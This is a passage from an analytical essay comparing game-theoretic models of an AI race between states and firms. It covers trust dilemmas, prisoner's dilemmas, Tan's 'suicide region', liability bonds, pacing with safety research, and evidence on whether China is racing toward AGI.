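| Assumptions | Pauses if the rival pauses, once *C* exceeds | Pauses even if the rival races, once *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
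| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 50% risk | 0 | 73 |
| 50% risk, but no faster than at 15% | 0 | 0.7 |

At a 50% risk, a state whose rival pauses should pause too, even if the only harm it would suffer from a catastrophe is losing the victory. Racing alone would make it almost certain to win, but half its wins would end in catastrophe, so its chance of a safe win would be no better than even.

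The threshold of 73 depends on the assumption that taking more risk makes a state faster. *B* is the risk divided by σ, so raising the risk from 15% to 50% raises *B* from 1.5 to 5. At 50% risk, a state that pauses while its rival races wins less than 1% of the time, down from 18% at 15% risk. The reckless rival almost always wins, so pausing hardly changes the chance of catastrophe. If we hold *B* at 1.5, so that a more dangerous race is no faster, the threshold falls from 73 to 0.7.

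This assumption is reasonable when the extra danger comes from skipping tests, because skipping them saves time. If superintelligence is dangerous because nobody knows how to control it, a state could face a 50% risk even if it skipped no tests, and the last line of the table is the better guide. A builder who believes that the danger comes from the technology itself can't rely on the figure of 73.

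More uncertainty lowers both thresholds because racing then gives a smaller advantage. Roussel and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their charts and also find that states are most tempted to race when evenly matched.

The pattern changes when one state is far ahead. If the frontrunner would win 90% of the time, both states race when *C* is below about 1. Between 1 and 3.7 they are in Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses because it would still win about two-thirds of the time, and the laggard races because that is its only real chance of winning. Above 3.7 both pause. The Trust situation disappears once the frontrunner's chance of winning passes about 79%, because the frontrunner can then choose safety whatever the laggard does. A leading company or state therefore has a weaker case for racing than one level with its rival.

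All of these thresholds for pausing alone depend on the pausing state still having a chance of winning. If a state that stops while its equal rival races is certain to lose, then with *W* at 1 it gets −0.15*C* by stopping and 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing. Racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is, because the danger is 15% whoever wins. Safe Harmony between equals would then depend on each state trusting the other, so the game would be Trust. "Pause" in this model is therefore more attractive than stopping with no chance of winning.

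Roussel and colleagues argue that *C*, as leaders perceive it, is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but *C* is a comparison between catastrophe and victory, and someone can worry more about AI while also wanting more badly to win. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper, they avoid claiming that states have crossed the threshold. They take current investment as a sign that the major powers still expect to benefit from racing.

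### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states deciding whether to build superintelligence face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They start from two beliefs held by advocates of racing: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. They do not defend these beliefs, but aim to show that anyone who holds them should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

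Seeking a decisive advantage could start a war. The advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Secrecy could prevent an attack, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. The rival could keep pace by stealing the research, and preventing the theft would give it more reason to attack.

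A state that avoided war might still lose control of the AI it built. A system can dominate every other military and every other AI only if its abilities grow very quickly, and rapid growth leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, but they argue that it is more likely if the racers are right about the military advantage.

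Finally, the few people in charge of a controllable superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. An American victory could therefore end American democracy, which many advocates of racing want to protect. This possibility brings *v* closer to 1, because it makes the builder's own success worse and more like the rival's.

A winner has to escape all three dangers. If it had an independent 90% chance of escaping each one, it would have about a 73% chance of escaping them all. A state that valued mutual restraint 80% as much as a clean victory would then prefer restraint, even if it were certain to finish first.

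Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with these payoffs, given here with the builder's first.

| Trust dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Builder races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman argue in general terms that the more mutual restraint improves on a mutual race, the less the rivals need to trust each other, so verification would not have to be perfect.

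The threshold is also low because restraining alone is worth 0, only slightly less than the 1 for a mutual race. An advocate of racing would say it is worth far less, because it leaves the state at the mercy of a superintelligent rival. If it were worth −20, the state would do better to restrain itself only if it thought its rival at least 72% likely to do the same. The game would still be a stag hunt, but mutual restraint would be much harder to reach.

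In another of their examples, restraint requires even more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers living under a Chinese superintelligence no better than extinction. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its own survival would build, since 10% is less than 20%. The United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

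So the rival argument can succeed in a trust dilemma if trust is low enough. But a builder who uses it there concedes that they would stop if they were sure the rival would stop too, so they have a reason to look for ways to become sure.

### Leaders who would rather win

Katzke and Futerman's payoffs make mutual restraint the best outcome for both states, though some leaders may rank the outcomes differently. If racing alone were worth 12 to each state instead of 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better by racing even if it trusted the other to hold back.

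They anticipate this objection and reply that advocates of racing want protection from a rival, not domination over it. The statements they quote cast some doubt on this. In 2024 Dario Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Mutual restraint would protect the United States from a Chinese superintelligence, but it would not provide that kind of superiority.

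Leaders' goals may also differ from their countries' interests. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor and list this as a limitation. An American governing party faces elections every few years, so it may favour a quick advantage over a long-term interest in avoiding catastrophe. A government could also prefer to be the only one racing while most of its citizens would rather nobody did.

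*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this objection. It defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety loses ground whatever the other does, so each cuts safety work to the lowest level at which its systems remain viable. The paper justifies this definition on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future.

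The conclusion follows easily because the definition of security doesn't include catastrophe. Leaders who ignore the danger may well behave this way. But people who make the rival argument have conceded the danger, so they can't leave it out of their payoffs. If they care about both winning and avoiding catastrophe, we have to ask how much they care about each.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI restrictions. Ash argues that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, so each can deter the other, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. In his view, a country that held back could not retaliate. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

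The post's answer is about what a country should do when its rival is holding back. The country gains by building only if the chance of success times the value of winning is larger than the chance of catastrophe times its harm. This sets a limit on the chance of catastrophe, above which building isn't worthwhile. If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the limit is 50%, close to Ash's figure. It falls to the 10% given earlier if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit, the game is a stag hunt. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the limit, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't building.

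The worse losing would be, the more the country needs to trust its rival to hold back. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. By our calculation, the country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 71%. Ash's fear of defeat can therefore keep two countries racing when both would rather stop, although it can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

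Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that advocates of racing are describing a prisoner's dilemma. They reject that description because they think racing is against a country's own interest. They think advocates exaggerate the benefits of winning and overlook the risks of speed, including the risk of provoking the rival to race.

### How large the prize must be

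In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a condition that separates the two games. Two countries each develop AGI at a baseline or accelerated rate. The first to succeed receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B* (a payoff here, not the speed advantage in the previous model). If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of finishing first.

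By accelerating while its rival does not, a country raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt, if *c* is larger. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 1.8, so a cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 a coordination game.

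| Payoffs to the two countries | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the baseline | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Only the first accelerates | 7.8, 4.2 | 5.8, 2.2 |
| Both accelerate | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |

If the rival accelerates, a country bears *c* whatever it does, so accelerating too adds no further loss and improves its chances. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium in both games. In the coordination game, a country does better to keep to the baseline if the chance that its rival will do so exceeds the ratio of the gain from accelerating alone to *c*. In this example, that ratio is 60%.

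This is a shared risk, like the one in the flammable house, but Conitzer's shared-risk game was never a prisoner's dilemma because each party gets its own benefit from building. When the danger is small, both are glad to have built. In the RAND model, only one country can finish first. If both accelerate, their chances of winning are the same as if neither had, and they have taken on the extra danger for nothing. A prisoner's dilemma under shared risk requires a prize that only one party can win, so two companies that could both profit from safe AI are in a different position from two states that each want to be the dominant power.

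The model assumes that one of the countries will certainly develop AGI, so the alternative to accelerating is building more slowly rather than not building at all. The cost *c* therefore covers only the danger that haste adds. If superintelligence would be almost as dangerous when built slowly, *c* could be small and the countries could be in a prisoner's dilemma about speed, even though both would prefer that nobody build it. Abraham and colleagues also assume that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and that the countries agree about the risks. They note that changing either assumption could change the strategies.

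They extend the model to a series of rounds, each of which may produce AGI. In the simplest version, each country chooses one rate of development and keeps to it until AGI arrives, and both earn returns from ordinary progress in AI in the meantime. Mutual restraint can then survive even if the original condition points to a prisoner's dilemma, provided that keeping to the baseline earns more before AGI arrives than accelerating alone. With *c* at 1, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 0.8 once AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, an extra 0.09 a round from keeping to the baseline would offset this gain. At 50%, it would take an extra 0.8 a round. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when each country thinks AGI is likely to arrive soon.

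Interim returns could just as easily favour speed, because a country or company that accelerates may sell better products sooner. Restraint could then fail even when *c* is large enough to make a one-off decision a coordination game. With *c* at 3 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, an extra return of about 0.13 a round from accelerating is enough to make restraint unstable.

Each country can also respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Abraham and colleagues consider an agreement under which both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. The threat of permanent acceleration works best when AGI is unlikely in any one round, because a country that breaks the agreement can then expect many rounds of lower returns. If AGI arrives in the next round, the other country has no chance to retaliate. The threat also depends on each country being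 able to see what the other is doing.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that including existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. Models can be much less encouraging when the parties also choose when to launch, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

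The current behavior of companies and states does not show which game they are playing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) writes that when she says AI is not clearly an arms race, people usually respond that the competitors say they are racing and are visibly going fast. She replies that going fast may not be good for them, even selfishly. The models support her reply, because two parties that are both racing could be in a prisoner's dilemma or in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt. To tell these apart, we would have to know what each would do if it were sure that the other had stopped, and neither has yet been in that position.

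## Whether a larger catastrophe deters a race

If a catastrophe would hurt both rivals equally, its size doesn't affect when they deploy the technology, according to David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revised in May 2026. But in the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, published in July 2026 by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, a more dangerous technology makes firms stop sooner. Both results can be right because the papers make different assumptions about what a rival does when one party holds back.

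### Why the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two states are close to finishing AGI, and the first to deploy it ends the race. Deploying costs *K*, and with probability *p* it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. If it goes well, the state that deployed wins a prize, *Z*, and the other gets nothing. (Tan calls the prize *V* and the cost *I*.)

The state that deploys first can expect

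(1 − *p*)*Z* − *pD* − *K*

The state that waits can expect −*pD*, because waiting gives it no protection from its rival's system. Deploying is therefore better if

(1 − *p*)*Z* − *pD* − *K* > −*pD*

The expected damage, *pD*, is on both sides, so we can remove it:

(1 − *p*)*Z* > *K*

Suppose *p* is 20%, the prize is worth 30 and deploying costs 8.

| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −4 | −184 |
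| Wait while the rival deploys | −20 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying | 16 | 16 |

A catastrophe ten times as bad makes both options much worse but leaves the difference between them at 16. The probability of catastrophe still matters, because the developer gets no prize if the system fails. In this example, deploying stops being attractive once *p* passes 73%.

At both values of *D* in the table, deploying is worse than if nobody had built anything, which would be worth 0. A state with no rival would deploy only if the prize was worth more than (*K* + *pD*)/(1 − *p*), which is 35 when *D* is 100. A state with a rival deploys once the prize is worth more than *K*/(1 − *p*), or 10. Between 10 and 35, it deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". When *D* is 1,000, the region runs from 10 to 260. The larger catastrophe doesn't change when states with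 rivals deploy, so they deploy at an expected loss over a much wider range of prizes.

The same cancellation appeared in the model by Roussel and colleagues when we assumed that a state that stopped was certain to lose.

A larger catastrophe can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own system is safer. Let *q* again be the risk from the rival's system. The advantage of deploying is then

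(1 − *p*)*Z* − *K* + (*q* − *p*)*D*

If *q* is 25% and *p* is 20%, the last term adds 5 when *D* is 100 and 50 when it is 1,000. Tan calls this term the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. It is premise 3 of the rival argument, and it favours building most strongly for those who fear catastrophe most. Two rivals can each believe that the other's system would be more dangerous, but at least one of them must be wrong. The term can also count against building. If a state thought its rival slightly safer, with a *q* of 18%, the term would subtract 20 when *D* is 1,000, which is more than the original advantage of 16. The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the two systems are equally dangerous.

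### What waiting is worth

Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where peace continues if neither side attacks. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so waiting is worth about 0. It would strike only if the prize exceeded (*K* + *pD*)/(1 − *p*), the same threshold as for a state with no rival. This threshold rises with *D*, so in the model a larger catastrophe deters a first strike. It doesn't deter a state from deploying AGI, because the model assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys immediately, at the same risk.

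We can relax that assumption by letting *b* be the chance that the rival deploys if the state waits, with nobody deploying otherwise. Waiting is then worth −*bpD*, and deploying is better only if

(1 − *p*)*Z* − *K* > (1 − *b*)*pD*

The damage now cancels out only when *b* is exactly 100%. In the example, deploying is better if *b* is above 20% when *D* is 100, above 92% when *D* is 1,000, and above 99.2% when *D* is 10,000. The required certainty rises with the damage, as in Conitzer's shared-risk game.

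The timing of the rival's deployment matters too. Tan assumes that more time for safety research lowers the risk, but he compares deploying now with a rival deploying now. If one state's restraint delayed the rival's deployment by a year, and research during that year cut the risk from 20% to 18%, then with *D* at 1,000 waiting would be worth −180 and deploying now −184, so waiting would be better even if the rival was certain to deploy eventually.

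Tan notes that the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues concerns a decision made before the race begins, whereas his own starts with the race under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. That assumption may fit the last days of a close race, but it has little bearing on decisions made years earlier, when each party can still affect what the other does. Tan expects the catastrophe to matter again if reliable monitoring shows that the rival is far from being able to deploy, since the leader can then put safety first. He warns that near the finish, the same monitoring could instead lead a state that sees it is about to lose to deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

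### Liability and a shared prize

Voluntary pauses would probably fail, in Tan's view, because they leave the payoffs as they are. He proposes two ways to change them.

The first is a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys. The penalty doesn't cancel because the state that waits has no matching term in its payoff. If the deployer faces a penalty of *X* after a catastrophe, deploying is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*K* + *pX*)/(1 − *p*). Someone deciding for both states would count the damage twice and deploy only if the prize exceeded (*K* + 2*pD*)/(1 − *p*). A penalty of 2*D* therefore makes a state act this way. With *D* at 100, this penalty raises the threshold from 10 to 60.

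Nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan concedes, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect. He suggests that developers put up money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not disaster follows. This would take less money than his formula requires, because the formula assumes that the developer pays only if a catastrophe happens. If the loss is certain, 2*pD* is enough, or 40 in the example instead of 200. For extinction, even this would be far beyond anyone's means, but a smaller bond would still narrow the suicide region, and Tan thinks bonds would work best against disasters that people survive.

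His other remedy is to share the prize. If the state that waits gets a fraction *S* of it, deploying is better only if

(1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)*Z* > *K*

The damage still cancels, but each state gains less from being first. When *D* is 100, the loser has to receive 42% of the prize to raise the threshold to 60. When *D* is 1,000, a joint decision-maker would use a higher threshold, and the loser has to receive 49% of the prize to match it. At an equal split, neither state has any reason to go first.

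Tan has in mind a "windfall clause", a treaty under which the winner hands over part of the gains. But he also assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain, and a state with that much power could ignore the treaty. The penalty has a similar weakness between states, because it needs an authority that can enforce it against both. Tan recommends using the treaty and the penalty together, partly because a state that expected total dominance might be willing to forfeit a bond.

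In this model, a limited AI disaster would do little to bring about the cooperation people sometimes hope for if it only persuaded states that *D* was larger. Under the saviour premium, that belief would make them hurry. The disaster would help if it led states to adopt penalties or prize-sharing. It might also help by raising their estimates of *p*. If those estimates rose from 20% to 50%, the prize would have to be worth at least 16, up from 10.

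### Firms that can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would do the same. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* begins with this exchange and examines what makes coordination hard.

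In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While the more advanced firm keeps going, there is some chance at each moment of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever, but there is no further risk once both have stopped.

If a firm continues for a short time after its rival has just stopped at the same level, it raises all its future profits by a certain proportion but may lose all of them in a disaster. It should stop once the proportional gain is no greater than the disaster rate. For example, if continuing would raise profits at 5% a year, the firm should continue if the disaster rate is 3% a year and stop if it is 8%.

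When firms can see each other perfectly, this condition sets a ceiling on the race. Suppose both firms reach the point where the condition first holds. If one stops, the other sees this and has no reason to continue, so it stops too. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and since each prefers that to racing on, neither goes past the ceiling. *Racing to Ruin* also sets a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress.

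The ceiling can still be dangerously high. In one of the paper's examples, advancing raises the value of a firm's own prize at a rate of 0.3 a year (if the unit of time is a year). For evenly matched firms, it adds a further 0.5 by taking market share from the rival. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows as the technology advances. The next table shows our calculations for this example and for one where the disaster rate starts twice as high.

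| | Years (rate starts at 0.2) | Chance of disaster by then | Years (rate starts at 0.4) | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping date for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% | 0 | 0% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% | 0.9 | 36% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% | 1.7 | 63% |

Doubling the disaster rate halves the length of the longest possible race, so danger deters these firms, unlike in Tan's model. But even perfectly informed firms may keep racing until disaster is more likely than not. Each counts the market share it could take from the other as a gain, although neither gains share when both advance. If they could commit to a common stopping date, they would ignore market share and stop much earlier.

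A disaster in this model costs the firms only their profits, so a more dangerous technology is one that makes disaster more likely. Tan instead varied how bad the disaster would be. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement, because if the firms' owners also feared for their lives, they would have more to lose by continuing and would stop sooner.

### Slow news

A firm may not learn at once that its rival has stopped. Until it does, it keeps advancing, so the rival falls behind and is still exposed to disaster. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing forever, and both firms may race until disaster is certain. *Racing to Ruin* notes that even with such a delay, there are still equilibria in which both firms stop.

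Firms can cooperate with slower news when the technology is more dangerous, because racing forever is then worth so little. In the paper's main example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, and the firms discount the future at 10% a year. With a disaster rate of 1 a year, racing firms survive about a year on average, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. That threshold rises to 35 years with a disaster rate of 2 and falls to 7 years with a rate of 0.6.

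When news is faster than this, all equilibria in the example end with both firms stopping. Each would still rather stop second, so they may overshoot the ceiling while each waits for the other to stop. But the second firm gains only what it can earn before it hears that the first has stopped. When news is quick, that gain is too small to justify a long wait, and the overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in the news.

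### Doubtful rivals

These results assume that each firm is sure the other is rational. *Racing to Ruin* then drops that assumption and lets each firm be, with some probability, a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Each firm knows its own type but only the odds that the other is the type that never stops. With the same disaster rate of 1 and average delay of two years, there are three zones of trust.

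| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | No firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once or all race forever |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms can still all stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever has an upper limit that falls as trust rises |

At a 50% chance, that upper limit is about 4%. The thresholds are low because the disaster rate is so high, and more danger again makes restraint easier. At a lower rate of 0.6, the high-trust zone would start at about 38%.

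However, high trust doesn't make the world safe. If each firm has a 50% chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is, and disaster then follows whatever the other does. Rational firms stop because the outcome is much better if the rival is rational too.

As news that a rival has stopped travels faster, restraint at some levels of trust becomes harder before it becomes easier. Firms can restrain themselves in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes it more tempting for a firm to break an agreement to stop together by continuing until it has proof that the other firm has stopped.

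The next table shows both effects when each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. The values are in years of current profit, and we calculated them from the paper's formulas.

| Average delay | Stop at the agreed time | Go on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
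| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The first two columns of values assume that a rational rival stops at the agreed time, and the last two assume that it continues until it has news. With a delay of 2.5 years, keeping the agreement is slightly better than waiting for proof, so rational firms can stop together. Below about 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof, so the agreement fails. With a delay of one year, stopping first is also still worse than never stopping, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes better than never stopping below about seven months, so with a delay of six months, rational firms no longer all race forever.

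The recovery is only partial. The limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 90% at six months and 30% with instant news. When trust is this low, a small improvement in monitoring could do harm, and a large one would not be enough without more trust.

### Slowing down while safety research catches up

A firm in *Racing to Ruin* can only stop for good. A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. The disaster rate is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, the rate is positive and may rise with the firm's distance from it. "Pacing" means staying level with safety research by advancing at the same speed.

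Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Two cutoffs for the disaster rate determine what firms do. If both race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so both prefer pacing if the disaster rate is higher than that amount. Against a rival that always races, a leader that slows down gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, so it gains from doing so only if the disaster rate is higher than that amount.

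| Disaster rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

If the disaster rate varies, the cutoffs apply to an "effective" rate, which is the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and an effective disaster rate of 0.9 falls between them. One firm starts with a small lead, exactly at the level safety research has reached. If it races, its future profits are worth 0.345 for each unit of current profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up, they are worth 0.340 if the rival then races on and, by our calculation, 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing. The firm therefore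 does better by slowing down only if its rival will then pace too.

In this middle region, a firm would race if its rival's path were fixed, whether the rival was racing or pacing. If both firms chose once, at the same time, they would face something much like a prisoner's dilemma. Firms can still keep pacing because each can see the other speed up and can respond by racing forever, as in the RAND model. This threat can sustain pacing exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing, so it doesn't work when the disaster rate is below the lower cutoff.

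Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 would rule out racing. But firms already far beyond the safe level may keep racing, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and safety research would take too long to catch up. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the original *g*, we find that two level firms would pause only if safety research would catch up in less than about a ninth of the average time to disaster.

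Companies also have internal models that outsiders can't see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it, during which the system is hidden and produces neither profits nor risk. The lag lets a firm break a pacing agreement and build a lead before its rival finds out, and the firm keeps that lead after the rival responds.

With a constant disaster rate and the figures above, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.2 units of time when the rate is 0.7, and up to 0.6 when it is 0.9. At rates of 1 or more, pacing survives any lag, because racing ahead isn't worthwhile even if it goes undetected. At rates below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag. Showing outsiders what a company has built internally would therefore matter most when the rate is between 0.5 and 1.

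### Whether restraint lowers the total risk

These models differ on whether one party's restraint lowers the total risk or the rival takes the same risk anyway. In Tan's model, the rival deploys at once, so restraint saves nobody. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rational rival stops when it sees the other firm stop, and the danger ends. If the rival is the type that never stops, Tan's result holds again. Racing is then worth more than stopping at any disaster rate, because the firm faces the same danger either way and earns profits by racing.

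A builder who cites the cancellation therefore has to show both that a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally and that the rival would go ahead just as soon and at the same risk. If restraint has even a small chance of stopping or delaying the rival, a large enough catastrophe makes restraint the better choice.

Stopping can also fail to lower the risk because the danger already exists. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers a technology that remains just as dangerous after firms stop, so stopping only prevents the disaster rate from rising further. A firm should stop when the proportional gain from continuing is no greater than the yearly increase in the disaster rate, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current disaster rate. Suppose the gain is 15% a year, the discount rate is 5%, and the disaster rate is rising by two percentage points a year. If the current disaster rate is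 5%, the limit is 0.02/0.10, or 20%, and the firm should stop. If the current disaster rate is 15%, the limit is 0.02/0.20, or 10%, and the firm should continue. More danger prolongs the race in this case because it makes the future that stopping would protect less valuable.

All three papers leave out an important kind of disagreement, in which one side fears catastrophe and the other dismisses it. Tan lets each state think its own system is safer, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the true disaster rate. A firm that thought the rate was much lower than its rival did would see no reason to stop when the rival stopped. It would look to the rival like the type that never stops, though evidence about the danger might still change the unworried firm's mind.

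The main results also assume two parties. Tan argues that the damage would still cancel out with more than two, and *Racing to Ruin* explains that the ceiling would still hold if all the firms could see one another perfectly. Trust is harder to extend to more parties. If a firm has five rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of stopping when the others do, the chance that all five will stop is only 33%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. A party with more rivals can do less to lower the total risk by holding back alone.

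## Whether the rival would build anyway, and less safely

People who make the rival argument about AI usually have a particular rival in mind. American officials mean China, and American companies mean China or one another. Nobody can directly observe whether that rival would build superintelligence if the builder held back, or whether the rival's system would be more dangerous, but both are questions of fact.

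### Whether China is racing

Many people in Washington take a race with China for granted. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the political scientist Graham Allison places AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", a contest between an established power and a rising one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote all three in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and disagree. They think China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They doubt that even the American government has raced consistently, since it has let Nvidia ship some advanced H200 chips to China.

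Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, calls the race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he describes the story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Chinese planning documents give this view some support. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led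 attempt at AGI.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than these plans suggest. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. They have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about 2 billion dollars, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI. But they have been close behind technically. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that Zhipu and DeepSeek had released models in 2024 that matched Western frontier performance. They added that Chinese developers now set the standard for open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Companies this capable might build superintelligence without a government plan, especially after someone else had shown that it was possible.

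Much of the evidence against a race comes from people who work together. Transformer's article is based largely on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also draw on his work. Published plans also wouldn't reveal a secret programme. But some of the people who say there is a race have had a financial interest in saying so. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One of the officials came to think the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

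In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI. This forecast is harder to refute, because a Chinese plan that leaves out AGI today doesn't contradict it.

### How long the builder would be holding back

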